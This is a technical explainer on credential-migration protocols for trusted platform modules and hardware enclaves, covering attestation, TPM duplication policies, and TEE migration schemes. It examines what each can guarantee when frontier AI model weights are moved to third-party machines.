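# Moving model weights between secure enclaves: what credential-migration protocols can and cannot guarantee

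## Trusted modules, enclaves and model weights

A trusted module is a protected chip or isolated software component that stores cryptographic keys and uses them without revealing them. Most recent PCs contain a Trusted Platform Module (TPM), because Windows 11 requires one. The equivalent for phones is the Mobile Trusted Module (MTM). When owners replace their devices, the keys sometimes have to move to the new ones. Credential-migration protocols, such as a 2007 design for mobile trusted modules, move a key from one module to another without exposing it in plaintext (unencrypted form) on the way.

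Developers of frontier AI models, the most capable of their day, have a similar problem. Their main asset is a very large file of numbers, the model weights, which they send to machines that other organisations own and run. Whether the guarantees that engineers worked out for keys also hold for model weights depends on what each mechanism protects and against whom.

### Trusted modules

An ordinary program holds its key in the computer's memory, where anyone who controls the operating system can copy it. A trusted module keeps the key out of that memory. The program passes data to the module, which signs or decrypts it and returns only the result. The Trusted Computing Group's *TCG Mobile Trusted Module Specification* (2008), from the industry consortium that also wrote the TPM standard, uses the term "shielded locations" for places where sensitive data can be stored safely and "protected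 capabilities" for the fixed set of commands that can access them.

A key under this protection is non-exportable, which strictly means that it never leaves its module. Every migration protocol relies on a weaker sense of the term, in which the key may leave in encrypted form for another approved module.

Modules have little storage, so they keep most of their keys on the ordinary disk, protected by key wrapping. Wrapping encrypts one key under another, so that only the holder of the second can recover the first. The storage root key (SRK), at the top of the hierarchy, stays in the module and wraps the keys below it, which may wrap others in turn. A thief who copies the disk gets the wrapped keys only as ciphertext and can't decrypt them without the module.

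Sealing adds a condition. The module encrypts a secret and ties it to a particular software state of the machine; later it decrypts the secret only if the machine is in that state again. To track the state, the module has registers that software can extend but cannot set to a value of its choosing. As the machine starts up, each component computes a hash of the next one (a short fingerprint that changes if any bit of the input changes) and sends it to the module, which then calculates:

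new register value = hash(old register value, hash of the component)

The final value depends on every component and the order in which they loaded. If any component changes, the sealed secret stays locked. However, the module relies on other components to take the measurements and send it the values, as Birkholz, Thaler and colleagues point out in *RFC 9334*, the Internet Engineering Task Force's 2023 reference document on attestation. An attacker who controls the first component to take measurements can therefore falsify all the later ones.

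The 2008 specification models a phone as a set of "engines", one each for the manufacturer, the network operator, an application provider and the user. The first three are remote owners. The phone holds their secrets under their policies, but they don't have physical possession of it. Their modules have extra commands for secure boot, which lets only authorised software start. The user, who has the phone, gets a local-owner module that permits any software. A model developer whose weights are in a customer's data centre is in the network operator's position, with the added risk that whoever has physical access to the machine may be the adversary.

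How well a module withstands attack depends on how it is built, which the specification does not prescribe. Dedicated chips resist tampering best, but their resistance has limits. At the Black Hat security conference in 2010, Christopher Tarnovsky described extracting the secrets of an Infineon TPM after six months of work, by probing the chip's internal wiring. Six months is a lot of effort to get one laptop's keys, but it might be worthwhile for the weights of a frontier model.

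### Hardware enclaves

A trusted module can generate keys, sign, decrypt and hash, but it has no command for running a neural network. A hardware enclave, also called a trusted execution environment (TEE), is a region of a processor or accelerator that can run almost any program and whose memory the machine's operator cannot read.

Pattern Labs and Anthropic's design paper *Confidential Inference Systems* (2025) lists three properties of such an enclave. The hardware keeps even the operating system's kernel out of the enclave's memory. Debugging tools such as breakpoints and traces do not work inside the enclave. The enclave can also produce a signed proof of the code it is running. Intel, AMD and Amazon's cloud division offer such enclaves around ordinary processors, and NVIDIA's H100, an AI accelerator, has the feature built in.

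In their threat model, Pattern Labs and Anthropic assume an attacker who controls every machine, network and storage system outside the enclave. Against that attacker, an enclave offers a weaker guarantee than encryption does. The Confidential Computing Consortium, the industry body whose definition they adopt, aims to make access to the enclave's contents economically or logically unviable while the program runs. The protection therefore depends on the attacker's budget, as does a TPM chip's resistance to probing.

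Enclaves matter for AI because inference, or running a model to produce answers, requires the processor to multiply inputs by the unencrypted weights. Homomorphic encryption would allow arithmetic on encrypted numbers, but Pattern Labs and Anthropic judged it too immature for the scale and speed of AI inference.

### An attestation check

Attestation is a signed statement by hardware of what it is and what software it runs, which a remote party can check. Birkholz and colleagues divide the work into three roles. The attester is the machine that produces evidence about itself. The verifier compares that evidence with reference values, which are measurements of software known to be good, and relies on the manufacturer's endorsement that the signing hardware is genuine. The relying party acts on the result. One of their use cases is a manufacturer that supplies a machine-learning model with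 its devices and wants to hide the model's details even from its customers. The manufacturer's server releases the model, or the key to an encrypted copy already on the device, only after the device passes attestation.

Suppose that a developer has put encrypted weights in a cloud provider's storage and kept the decryption key on a server of its own. A machine at the cloud provider asks for the key. In the reference design of Pattern Labs and Anthropic, with a freshness check added, the exchange goes like this:

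1. The developer's key server sends a nonce, a random number for one use only.
2. The enclave generates a fresh pair of keys, one public and one private. The hardware signs a document that contains the nonce, the public key and a hash of the program in the enclave.
3. The key server checks the signature against the manufacturer's certificate, compares the nonce with the one it sent, and looks for the hash on the developer's list of approved programs.
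4. If everything matches, the server encrypts the weights' key under the enclave's public key and sends it. Only that enclave has the private key that opens the message.

If an employee of the cloud provider adds a line to the program that writes the decrypted weights to disk, the hash changes and the key server does not send the key. If the employee replays a signed document from last week, the nonce is wrong. The IETF's draft specification *Nonce Extension for CMP/EST* (2024) notes that using a nonce requires an extra round trip between the machines. Sending a decryption key only after such checks is called key release.

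The check establishes only which program is running, so an approved program with an exploitable bug still passes. Birkholz and colleagues distinguish trustworthiness, a quality of the other system, from trust, a choice somebody makes about that system. Deciding which hashes to approve is a choice of this kind, and the cryptography cannot improve it.

### Model weights and why they travel

Model weights are the learned numbers that make up a trained AI model, and anyone who has them and suitable hardware can run the model. In *Securing AI Model Weights*, the research organisation RAND (2024) explains that weights appeal to thieves because training a model costs far more than running it. Training reportedly cost $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra, while RAND estimated that running a finished model cost less than half a cent per thousand tokens (a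 token is a word or a piece of one). A thief avoids the cost of training and can also remove the developer's restrictions and monitoring. By 2024, RAND counted one case, arguably two, in which one of the best models of its time had leaked irreversibly. The two models came from Meta and the French company Mistral.

Large models can now run on less powerful hardware. *DeepInfer-Mac* (2026) describes running a DeepSeek model with about 748 billion weights on a laptop with 24 gigabytes of memory.

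RAND also defined five security levels by the attacker that a system could probably withstand: amateurs at SL1, professional opportunists at SL2, criminal syndicates and insiders at SL3, most standard operations of leading state-backed groups at SL4, and most top-priority operations of the most capable states at SL5, which RAND considered out of reach in 2024. The labels are still in use, and a 2026 standard specifies SL5 in detail. Its "SL5 weight enclave" is an isolated network inside one guarded building, not a hardware enclave.

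A developer that trains a model in one data centre needs others to serve its users, so never moving the weights, though the simplest way to protect them, is commercially almost useless. Pattern Labs and Anthropic give further reasons to send weights outside the developer's own buildings: cloud providers have the computing capacity, "edge" providers closer to users reduce delay in real-time applications, and some customers want the model on their own premises. In each case, the developer wants the host to run the model without being able to read its weights.

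The last kind of move has already happened. In August 2025 Los Alamos National Laboratory (2025), a US nuclear weapons laboratory, announced that its Venado supercomputer was running OpenAI's o3 model on a classified network. *What happened when they installed ChatGPT on a nuclear supercomputer*, a Vox article by Keating (2026), reports that an OpenAI representative brought the weights in locked metal briefcases, with armed security. *Teun van der Weij's shortform* reproduces this account. Briefcases and guards protect the weights in transit, but they don't affect what the receiving machine does with the files.

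### A 32-byte key and a 3.6-terabyte model

A fixed example helps to compare keys with weights. Brown, Rivera and colleagues (2026), in *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft*, model an attack on a system roughly like GPT-4, with 1.8 trillion parameters of 16 bits each:

1.8 × 10¹² × 16 bits = 2.88 × 10¹³ bits = 3.6 terabytes

This size is illustrative and doesn't describe any current model, but it is plausible. Pattern Labs and Anthropic put the largest models of 2025 at between hundreds of billions and a few trillion parameters. Files can be much smaller than the parameter count suggests, because developers often store each weight in fewer bits. The DeepSeek model in *DeepInfer-Mac* has less than half as many weights as the example, but takes up 337.6 gibibytes on disk, roughly a tenth of the example's size.

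A typical modern encryption key is 32 bytes long and can be written as 64 characters. The example model is about 112 billion times larger. It takes 48 minutes to transfer at 10 gigabits per second, or more than three days at 100 megabits per second.

Encryption makes this difference almost irrelevant during transfer. The developer encrypts the 3.6 terabytes under a 32-byte key, then encrypts that key under another one, a technique called envelope encryption. The ciphertext can then travel over any network or sit in any storage bucket, and the developer only has to move 32 bytes safely. This is why a protocol for phone credentials is useful here. But once the destination decrypts the weights, 3.6 terabytes of plaintext sit in the memory of somebody else's machines, and an attacker who can read that memory doesn't need the key.

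### Five guarantees

A remote owner who sends a secret to another machine could want five separate guarantees, and a protocol can provide some without the others.

- Secrecy in transit means that anyone who intercepts or stores the transfer learns nothing useful from it. Standard encryption provides this for a file of any length. Pattern Labs and Anthropic add the caveat that a thief can keep the ciphertext for years, until the key leaks or somebody breaks the cipher.

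- Control of the destination means that the secret becomes usable only on machines that satisfy the remote owner's policy. Attestation and key release are the usual means, and the guarantee is as good as the policy and the hardware that signs the evidence.

- Exclusivity means that the secret is live in one place only, so that migration moves it and does not copy it. Encryption contributes nothing to this, since the sender still has whatever it had before. Something has to disable or delete the copy at the source, and the remote owner needs a reason to believe that it happened. A developer that serves one model from several sites would want the same guarantee as a count: as many live copies as it has authorised, with no forgotten backup.

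- Confinement in use means that the destination can use the secret while its operator still cannot extract it. For a key, one chip does the whole job. The example model would fill at least 45 accelerators with 80 gigabytes of memory each, all of them holding their share of the weights in plaintext and passing intermediate results to one another.

- Revocation means that the remote owner can make a copy useless after it has left, even in a thief's hands. For credentials this is comparatively easy: a phone operator's network can stop accepting a stolen subscriber key, and the key is then worthless, because its whole value lay in being accepted. A stolen model needs no network to accept it. It runs on the thief's own hardware.

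## The 2007 protocol for moving credentials between mobile trusted modules

The architecture behind mobile trusted modules, published in June 2007, did not define how a phone operator should install its secrets on a phone it had never handled. *On the deployment of Mobile Trusted Modules* (Schmidt, Kuntze and Kasper, 2007) proposed a procedure for this and another for moving the secrets when the customer changes phones. One intended use was to replace the SIM card with software, so that a subscriber's credentials could pass from the old phone to the new one over a short-range link.

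The architecture has changed since 2007. Version 2 of the Trusted Computing Group's *TCG Mobile Reference Architecture* came out in August 2023, and the group's *TCG Guidance on Mobile Reference Architecture (MRA)* describes its alignment with newer TPMs and hardware enclaves. The 2007 protocol is still worth examining in detail because it covers the whole migration, from request to deletion, in a few messages.

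### Who gets which module

Schmidt and colleagues distinguish two local parties, the device owner and the user, who can be different people. The Trusted Computing Group's *Protection Profile PC Client Specific Trusted Platform Module TPM Family 1.2* (2008), a list of security requirements for PC chips, gives the example of a company where the IT department owns the computer and an employee uses it. The remote parties are the manufacturer and the remote owners, such as a phone operator or service provider. Each party has a "trusted subsystem" on the phone, made up of its engine, the services the engine runs and the hardware it uses. Each party sets the security policy and configuration of its own subsystem.

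Every subsystem needs a module with its own keys, and Schmidt and colleagues compare three ways to provide one. A standard TPM keeps all keys in a single hierarchy for the device owner, so a malicious owner might access the operator's keys or disable the module for everyone. Software emulation gives each party a separate hierarchy but leaves the root keys outside tamper-resistant hardware. They choose a slightly modified TPM that hosts several virtual modules, one for each subsystem. A proxy service passes each engine's commands to the right virtual module, and a manager inside the chip keeps the virtual modules separate.

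The parties don't all get the same kind of module. The Trusted Computing Group's 2008 specification lets the holder of a local-owner module disable it or clear its ownership, much as on a PC. It excludes the commands for this from remote-owner modules and forbids those modules to accept "physical presence", a form of authorisation in which somebody proves they are at the machine. These restrictions matter to an operator because the person holding the phone should not be able to disable the operator's module or clear its ownership.

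The Trusted Computing Group made the standard migration commands compulsory for local-owner modules but optional for remote-owner ones. The operator's credentials are stored in a remote-owner module, which may therefore have no migration commands.

### Take-ownership

Take-ownership starts on a phone that has booted into a known good state and is running the manufacturer's engine. This engine installs a blank engine for the future remote owner, such as an operator, and the physical module opens a new virtual module for it. The virtual module generates an endorsement key pair, which identifies it from then on. An installer that generated the keys elsewhere and loaded them could keep a copy.

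The blank engine must then prove that it is blank. Normally a verifier in the manufacturer's subsystem on the phone compares measurements of the engine with reference values that the operator has signed. The verifier is on the phone to reduce communication. If the phone has no suitable reference values, the engine can attest to a remote party instead. Without either check, the operator might give its secrets to an engine that someone had tampered with.

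Next, the engine uses a temporary key to encrypt its public endorsement key, its certificate, the attestation data and a statement of its purpose. It encrypts the temporary key with the operator's public key and sends the encrypted data and key to the operator. The phone must already have the operator's correct public key, either from the manufacturer or through a protected channel, because an impostor who supplied a forged key could become the remote owner.

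The operator checks the attestation and the purpose. If it accepts them, it signs the subsystem's certificate and writes a security policy for this subsystem. It also adds a setup configuration and issues signed reference values for the finished version, so that the phone can verify the subsystem locally later. It encrypts all of this under the engine's endorsement key. The engine decrypts the reply and installs the contents, which completes the engine.

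Schmidt and colleagues describe no nonce in this exchange, so an eavesdropper could record the engine's message and send it again later. Doing so would gain little, since only the virtual module with the private endorsement key can read the operator's reply. Key release in the design of Pattern Labs and Anthropic similarly involves sending an attested public key and receiving a reply encrypted under it. A developer could use the exchange to put both a policy and a decryption key on a customer's machine.

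### The migration, step by step

The migration protocol assumes that the same remote owner has taken ownership of a subsystem on both the old phone (the source) and the new phone (the target).

1. The device owner of the source asks the operator's subsystem to migrate. If any program could make this request, malware could send away a subscriber's credentials unnoticed.

2. The source sets up a secure channel to the target. The keys get separate encryption later, but on an open link an eavesdropper could read both phones' configurations and policies and tamper with the messages that lead up to the transfer.

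3. The target verifies the source locally and stops with an error if the operator has revoked it. The target is about to adopt the source's root key and policy, so without this check a compromised phone could plant keys that an attacker already knows.

4. The target asks its own device owner for consent. Otherwise a stranger nearby could load credentials onto somebody's phone.

5. The target generates a nonce and sends it to the source, together with its current state, its certificate and its security policy. Without the last three, the source would have no basis for a decision. Without the nonce, an attacker could feed the target a recording of an earlier migration, with outdated keys and rules.

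6. The source verifies the target's state and decides whether its policy and configuration are acceptable. If it skipped this, the credentials could go to a phone whose modified software reads them out, or whose policy lets them travel on to anyone.

7. The source locks its own current state to the nonce. Schmidt and colleagues don't explain the lock further. If it freezes the subsystem for this one migration, it stops the source from creating new keys that the target would never receive, and from starting a second transfer to a third phone.

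8. The source generates a symmetric migration key, serialises its subsystem (turns it into a single file) and encrypts the file under that key. It binds the migration key to an acceptable configuration of the target. Without the binding, the target could pass the check in step 6 and then restart with different software before opening the file.

9. The source sends the bound key and the encrypted file, which contains the whole key hierarchy including the SRK, the security policy and the configuration. Without the SRK, the other keys would arrive as ciphertext that the target could not open. Without the policy, they would arrive with no rules for their use.

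10. The target decrypts the file and uses the source's SRK as its own. It verifies the policy and the configuration, then rebuilds the internal structure of the source. A target that did not verify them might run the operator's keys under rules that it cannot enforce.

11. The source learns that the migration has succeeded and deletes its key hierarchy. If it doesn't, both phones hold the credentials.

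In key release, the party that wants proof chooses the nonce. Here the target chooses it, although the source wants to check the target's state. The source therefore can't use the nonce to tell whether the state report is fresh. The nonce only protects the target, which can detect an old file because it is tied to an earlier nonce.

Two other parts of the protocol may close the gap. A secure channel with fresh keys would block replayed messages, but Schmidt and colleagues don't specify how the phones set up the channel. The binding in step 8 is stronger, because a target that had sent an outdated report still could not decrypt the file while it remained in its current state. A developer adapting this protocol to move the key to its weights should keep the binding and also have the source choose a nonce.

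### The storage root key leaves its module

The TPM standard originally treated the chip as a fixed part of one machine, but *simTPM* (2019), a design for phones, lists "movability" among its objectives, for cases such as a virtual machine that moves to another host. The 2007 protocol leaves the chip in place and moves everything in the virtual module, including the root key.

Moving the SRK broke a basic rule in the Trusted Computing Group's profile for PC chips, which classes the SRK as a non-migratable key, meaning one that cannot leave a specific TPM. Other types of key may move under set rules. Schmidt and colleagues therefore proposed changing the phone specification to let a complete key hierarchy migrate if both environments belong to the same stakeholder and a security policy on each platform permits the move.

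Ryan (2009) writes in *Introduction to the TPM 1.2* that the private half of a non-migratable key never leaves the TPM "except encrypted by another key". The encrypted copies are stored on the computer's disk. The SRK is not exported even in encrypted form, and the copies are safe as long as it stays in its chip. With this change, a second module that receives the SRK can open any of them, even from a copy of the disk made years earlier.

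In the 2007 protocol, the operator's keys are non-exportable only in the weaker sense. An operator that used to rely on the strict sense, which rests on a physical property of one chip, now has to rely on the policy and the software that applies it.

A TPM 1.2 chip also has a random secret called tpmProof, which it uses to identify its own blobs (encrypted files). The chip checks for this secret when it loads a non-migratable key, as Ryan explains, and when it unseals data. A target with the source's SRK but its own tpmProof would therefore reject many of the migrated items. Schmidt and colleagues don't list tpmProof among the things that move. It may well be included, since the source serialises its whole instance, but someone implementing the protocol from the description alone could easily miss it.

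The target has to replace its own SRK. Ryan notes that replacing a TPM's SRK makes all its existing storage keys unusable, so owners probably do it only when they dispose of the machine. A new phone has no stored data to lose, but on one already in use, the operator's subsystem would lose whatever it had stored under the old SRK.

The Trusted Computing Group's 2008 specification allows manufacturers to install the SRK of a remote-owner module in advance and make it immutable. A module built this way can't make the exchange, so it can't be the target of a migration.

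In an envelope-encryption scheme for model weights, the top-level key has the same role as the SRK, so sending it to a new machine requires as much care as sending the weights in plaintext.

### The same remote owner at both ends

Two parties exchanging a secret often need a third party they both trust. The 2007 protocol needs no third party during the transfer because the phones apply decisions the operator made earlier, at take-ownership. The operator's policy governs the subsystem on each phone, its signature is on both certificates, and its reference values let each phone check that the other is healthy. Schmidt and colleagues point out that two phones side by side can therefore complete the transfer directly, without a server.

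The same assumption rules out migration when a customer changes operators, because that move would involve two remote owners and the source would have to accept a policy that its own operator did not write. *Remote Credential Management with Mutual Attestation for Trusted Execution Environments* (2018) describes a later protocol for hardware enclaves that brings back a third party to check both ends and start the migration.

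Local checks can also be out of date. Under the 2008 specification, an operator revokes old reference certificates by raising a counter in the phone's module. The Trusted Computing Group lets manufacturers cap this counter at 4,095 and advises against raising it more than once a day. Daily increases would use it up in about eleven years. A target that has had no contact with the operator for a week won't have received that week's revocations, so it could accept a source that the operator has already blocked.

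A model developer can easily meet the protocol's main assumption, because it can be the remote owner both in its own data centre and at a cloud provider. It has much less use for the protocol's advantage, because data centres are normally online and a developer with a few dozen sites would want to approve and record every transfer. It can't do either if two machines hand over the key between themselves.

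### Replicas

In three sentences on deletion, Schmidt and colleagues say that the source should "ultimately delete" its hierarchy after receiving notice of success, or delete it before sending the file, as their diagram shows for simplicity. Without deletion, they write, the subsystems are replicated and "by themselves indistinguishable to the remote owner". They add that whether to delete may depend on the policies of the use case. An operator can therefore set by policy whether migration is exclusive.

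The replicas are indistinguishable because the file contains the identity key that a module uses to sign its attestations. The module stores this key under the SRK, so it moves with the rest of the hierarchy. If the source keeps its copy, two phones can sign with the same key and report the same approved software. A remote owner that challenges either phone gets a correct answer about its software, but can't tell from the attestation how many such phones exist.

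The remote owner has to trust the source to delete its copy. This is reasonable if the source runs approved software and the policy requires deletion. But the source sends nobody evidence of the deletion, and the operator may not know that a migration took place.

The hardware may not make the deletion permanent either. The Trusted Computing Group requires mobile modules to have secure non-volatile storage, but it only recommends protection against replay, which it considered uneconomical for some implementations. On a phone without that protection, somebody with physical access could save the storage contents before the migration and restore them afterwards, which would give the module its old keys back.

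A counter that only goes up can expose an old copy of this kind if the attacker can't reset the counter too. The 2008 specification does not require counters to be in tamper-resistant hardware. The Trusted Computing Group presented this as a temporary concession and intended to tighten the rule as soon as phones could support it.

An operator may notice a replica when both phones connect to its network, and can then block it. A model developer may never learn that a second copy of its weights exists, so if it adopted the 2007 protocol, the optional part would be the most important one to include.

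### The prototype and the missing analysis

Schmidt and colleagues built a prototype of the trusted engines and services on Turaya, an existing security platform. Turaya uses a microkernel, a very small operating-system core, to run an ordinary operating system alongside isolated compartments. Each engine has its own Linux compartment and reaches its virtual module through a driver. The prototype supports the claim that several parties can have separate subsystems on one device, but it is little evidence for the migration protocol, because the paper reports no trial migration between two devices. The paper also gives no measurements, such as transfer time or the size of the serialised subsystem.

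The paper also contains no formal proof. A proof would require defining what an attacker can do (record messages, replay them, take over one of the phones) and showing that no combination of these actions yields the keys or a second live copy. It would also require settling what the lock in step 7 does and what the target's nonce proves.

The paper doesn't cover interrupted transfers. If the source deletes its keys first and the file gets lost, the credentials are gone, but if it waits for a confirmation that never arrives, two live copies remain. The Trusted Computing Group did plan for interruptions when a module replaces its reference certificates. The phone should create the complete new set before it raises the counter that invalidates the old one. Otherwise, a phone whose battery died between the two steps might be unable to start. This order is safe for certificates because two valid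 sets do no harm for a few minutes, but with credentials it would produce replicas that the remote owner cannot tell apart.

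## Rules that decide where a key may go

In the 2007 protocol, software on the two phones applies the operator's migration policy. A TPM chip can enforce some rules of this kind in hardware, even if the operating system is compromised. Whoever creates a key chooses its rules, and the chip checks every later export request against them.

### Three classes of key in TPM 1.2

The last revision of TPM 1.2, which includes the Trusted Computing Group's *TPM Main Part 3 Commands* (2011), has three classes of key. Non-migratable keys, such as the storage root key (SRK), stay with the chip that generated them. The chip can sign a certificate that a key is non-migratable, which assures a remote party that no other chip has the key.

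A migratable key has its own migration password. The TPM's owner authorises a destination public key, and anyone who knows the password can then have the TPM re-encrypt the migratable key under that public key. The TPM does not check where the private half of the destination key is. It may be in another TPM or in a file on a laptop, so a remote party can't assume that a migratable key is in protected hardware.

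Certifiable migratable keys let remote owners allow backups and replacements while keeping control of where a key goes. The creator of such a key names a migration authority, and the chip stores a hash of the authority's public key with the new key. The key can go only to the authority or to a destination the authority has approved with a signature. An authority that only signs approvals never handles the key. The chip can certify which authority controls a key, so a bank or phone operator can decide whether to trust that authority. A model developer acting as the authority could leave a key on a cloud provider's machine, and the provider could not export it without the developer's signature.

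### Duplication in TPM 2.0

TPM 2.0 replaces the three classes with attributes and a general policy language. The Trusted Computing Group's *TPM 2.0 Library* page dates the current version to March 2026, but the rules described here come from an earlier edition, the group's *Trusted Platform Module Library* (2019), which uses the word "duplication" instead of "migration". Duplication lets a key become the child of additional parent keys, in the same module or another one. The original stays where it was, so duplication does not ensure that the new location holds the only copy.

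Two attributes determine whether a key can leave:

- With both fixedTPM and fixedParent set, the key stays in the module that created it and no duplicate is possible. This is the strict sense of non-exportable.
- With both clear, the key is a "duplication root", which the module can export directly.
- With only fixedParent set, nobody can export the key by itself, but it goes wherever its parent goes.

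The standard forbids the remaining combination, fixedTPM without fixedParent.

A key with only fixedParent set can still move to another machine, because exporting a storage key also exports everything below it. The storage key contains the secret that decrypts its children, so they need no re-encryption, and even children created after the export will open at the destination. A developer who checked only fixedParent on the key to its weights could therefore miss that the key was usable on ten machines. The Trusted Computing Group warns that a parent key may have been generated in software, so a key's place in the hierarchy guarantees its protection only if fixedTPM is set.

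The creator of a top-level key in TPM 2.0 can let a whole hierarchy move, as in the 2007 design, by leaving both attributes clear. The secret seed from which the chip derives its top-level keys still stays in the original chip.

The third attribute, encryptedDuplication, controls how a key is protected during export. An exported key can have two layers of encryption. Only the new parent key can remove the outer layer. The inner layer uses a symmetric key, supplied by the requester or generated by the module, which the destination must receive separately. Both layers are optional by default. If the request specifies neither an inner layer nor a new parent, the module outputs the private key in plaintext. Setting encryptedDuplication prevents this by requiring both.

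To duplicate a key, the requester must satisfy the key's policy, which the module stores as a single hash. A password alone is never enough. The requester runs a series of commands that each assert one condition, and the module adds each condition to a running hash, much as it records software at start-up. If the result matches the stored hash, the module allows the duplication. Nobody can edit the policy of an existing key. The Trusted Computing Group explains that if they could, a party relying on a key would not know whether a version with weaker conditions existed.

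### A key with one permitted destination

Suppose a developer wants to move a key, K, from module A in its own data centre to module B at a cloud provider and nowhere else. K decrypts the key to the model weights. TPM 2.0 has a policy command for this purpose. According to the manual page *tpm2_policyduplicationselect(1)* from tpm2-tools, an open-source set of command-line tools, it restricts duplication to a specific new parent.

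1. Module B creates a storage key, P, with fixedTPM and fixedParent set, and the cloud provider sends its public part to the developer. The "Name" of P is a hash of this public part, which includes the attributes.

2. The developer checks that P is in a genuine TPM. It encrypts a challenge that a module can open only if it holds both P and the endorsement key that the manufacturer certified.

3. The developer calculates the policy for K:

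   policy = hash(zeros, code of the policy command, Name of P, 0)

The last 0 means that the policy does not include K's Name. It can't, because K's Name depends on K's public part, which already contains the policy.

4. Module A creates K with this policy, with fixedTPM and fixedParent clear and encryptedDuplication set.

5. To start the transfer, the developer runs the policy command on module A with the Names of K and P. The hashes match. Module A encrypts K under the inner key, then under a second key derived from a random seed, and protects the seed with P's public key.

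6. Module B recovers the seed with the private half of P and removes both layers, using the inner key that the developer sent separately. It verifies an integrity code and wraps K under P for storage.

If an administrator at the cloud provider now tries to send K on to module C, module B refuses the export. The parent key in module C has a different Name from P, so the hash does not match K's policy. A parent key generated in software fails for the same reason. The administrator could not have replaced the policy while K was on its way to module B, because the policy is in K's public part, which the integrity code covers.

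Module A never performs the check in step 2. It would export K even to a P that existed only in software if the developer had put that P's Name in the policy. The attributes in step 1 are also easy to omit. In the example transfer in tpm2-tools' *tpm2_duplicate(1)*, the new parent has neither fixedTPM nor fixedParent set. This is good enough for a demonstration, but a developer could not tell from such a key's public part that it was confined to one module.

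The policy identifies a key in module B but does not restrict the software on that module's machine. The developer can add an alternative branch to the policy that allows K to be used only while the module's registers show approved software. This condition also moves with K, and it matters a great deal for weights because a TPM is much too slow to decrypt 3.6 terabytes. The TPM has to use K to decrypt the weights' key and then pass that key to a faster processor, after which the TPM's export rules no longer apply to that key.

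Naming one destination in advance is also inflexible, because K can't go to a replacement if the machine with module B fails. A command called TPM2_PolicyAuthorize solves this by accepting any policy that a chosen authority has signed, so the developer can approve new destinations later, much like a migration authority in TPM 1.2. However, an old approval stays valid when the developer signs a new one. The Trusted Computing Group also provides a variant that accepts only a policy matching the one stored in the chip's own memory, so overwriting the stored policy cancels the previous approval.

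### Three attested channels

TPM duplication leaves it to the remote owner to check the destination, start the transfer and clean up afterwards. Shepherd, Akram and Markantonakis put these tasks into one protocol for hardware enclaves in *Remote Credential Management with Mutual Attestation for Trusted Execution Environments*. A "trusted service manager", run by the device manufacturer or a contractor, directs the migration:

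1. The manager and the source enclave attest to each other and open an encrypted channel. The manager orders the migration, and the source unseals the credentials and acknowledges.

2. The manager and the target enclave attest to each other and open a second channel. The target confirms that it is ready.

3. The manager tells the source where to find the target, for example by its IP address.

4. The source and the target attest to each other and open a third channel, over which the source sends the credentials directly.

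5. The target puts the credentials into its secure storage and reports success to both the source and the manager.

6. The manager orders the source to delete its copy. The source does so and acknowledges.

The manager gives the orders but never receives the credentials, so stealing its records would not expose them. A developer could act as the manager for its own weights, which would give it a record of every transfer.

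Each channel begins with a three-message exchange in which each side chooses a nonce and a fresh Diffie–Hellman value (a public number from which two parties can calculate a shared secret). Each side then signs a hash of both identities, both nonces and both values, and sends an attestation containing both nonces. The nonces let each side tell that the other's attestation is fresh, which the source in the 2007 protocol cannot do.

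The source keeps its copy until the target has confirmed storage, so a broken connection can leave two copies but never none. A missing final acknowledgement indicates to the manager that a second copy may exist. The acknowledgement is only a message from the source, and whether a remote owner can believe it is a separate problem.

Shepherd and colleagues checked the protocol with Scyther, an automated tool, and found no attack. Scyther works symbolically, which means it assumes that an encrypted message reveals nothing without the right key. It searches for any sequence of messages that would break a stated property. The attacker in this model, called a Dolev–Yao attacker, controls the whole network and can read, block, alter and invent messages.

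The Scyther result depends on the properties tested and on the model's assumptions, which are perfect cryptography and trustworthy enclaves with sound random numbers and secure storage. An attacker who extracted an attestation key from a real chip could pose as the target, pass the check in step 4 and receive the credentials. The Scyther result would still be correct because the model excludes this attack, but that is a large exclusion for frontier weights.

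The tested properties include the secrecy of the credentials and session keys, and whether each party was really talking to the other. None of them covers deletion. Scyther verified the messages exchanged around the deletion order, but it could not establish that the source's storage was empty afterwards.

Replay protection is also less certain than the paper suggests. Shepherd and colleagues list "non-injective agreement" as their test for it. By the usual definition, this property allows one run by the sender to match several runs by the receiver, as happens in a replay. The fresh nonces probably prevent replays anyway, but injective agreement would have been the right property to test.

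### Other ways to authorise a move

A phone may hold credentials from several companies, and the party that manages its enclave should not be able to read them all. *Practical and Privacy-Preserving TEE Migration* (Arfaoui, Gharout and colleagues, 2015) addresses this case. Each service provider, such as a bank, has an isolated "security domain" in the enclave. An administrator, typically the network operator or phone manufacturer, runs the migration software in its own domain.

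The user brings the two phones close together and logs in on both. The source phone then requests permission from each service provider. The provider asks the administrator whether the target phone is known to be compromised. It then has a new domain created on the target and takes sole control of that domain by changing its keys. Next, it sends the source phone an authorisation token and a re-encryption key. The token is a signature over the provider's identity, both phones' certificates and a timestamp, so it is valid only for a limited time and for one transfer between these two phones.

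The provider calculates the re-encryption key from the source domain's private key and the target domain's public key. This key converts data encrypted for the source domain into data encrypted for the target without decrypting it, so the administrator's software can move the credentials without seeing them. The operation took about 4 milliseconds on a Galaxy S III phone. A cloud provider could use the same technique to re-encrypt a developer's wrapped key for another site. But the time limit is in the token, which the target's software checks. The re-encryption key does not expire, so anyone who kept it could convert other data encrypted for the same source domain.

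Arfaoui and colleagues validated the protocol with AVISPA, another automated checker. They checked only whether the credentials stay secret, and they assumed that the user's login and the key agreement between the phones had already succeeded. They also assumed that the administrator is curious but follows the protocol, and they accept that a malicious administrator could obtain the credentials. They suggest attesting the phones but did not include attestation in the model.

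All these protocols need the old device to be working when the new one arrives. Kostiainen, Asokan and Afanasyeva (2011), in *Towards User-Friendly Credential Transfer on Open Credential Platforms*, designed a transfer for users who give up one phone before they have the next. The old phone encrypts its credentials and a password chosen by the user for a backup server built on a hardware security module (a tamper-resistant device for storing keys). When the user enters the password on the new phone, the server checks that it matches and sends the credentials encrypted for that phone. The password is therefore the weak point, and Kostiainen and colleagues suggest limiting the rate of guesses and using a separate password to reduce the risk from phishing.

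When an issuer doesn't want its credentials copied, the old phone backs up only a signed delegation to the server. The server later signs a further delegation to the new phone, and the issuer checks both signatures and reissues the credential. Shepherd and colleagues wrote that nobody had formally analysed this design, but Kostiainen and colleagues reported validating it with AVISPA.

The backup server can decrypt the copyable credentials, which Arfaoui and colleagues regard as its main weakness. TPM 2.0 allows a recovery service without this problem. The old machine exports its key to the service with an inner layer of encryption, whose password the service never receives. When a new machine is available, the service's TPM replaces the outer layer with one for that machine, and the user enters the password there to remove the inner layer. The old and new machines never have to be online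 at the same time.

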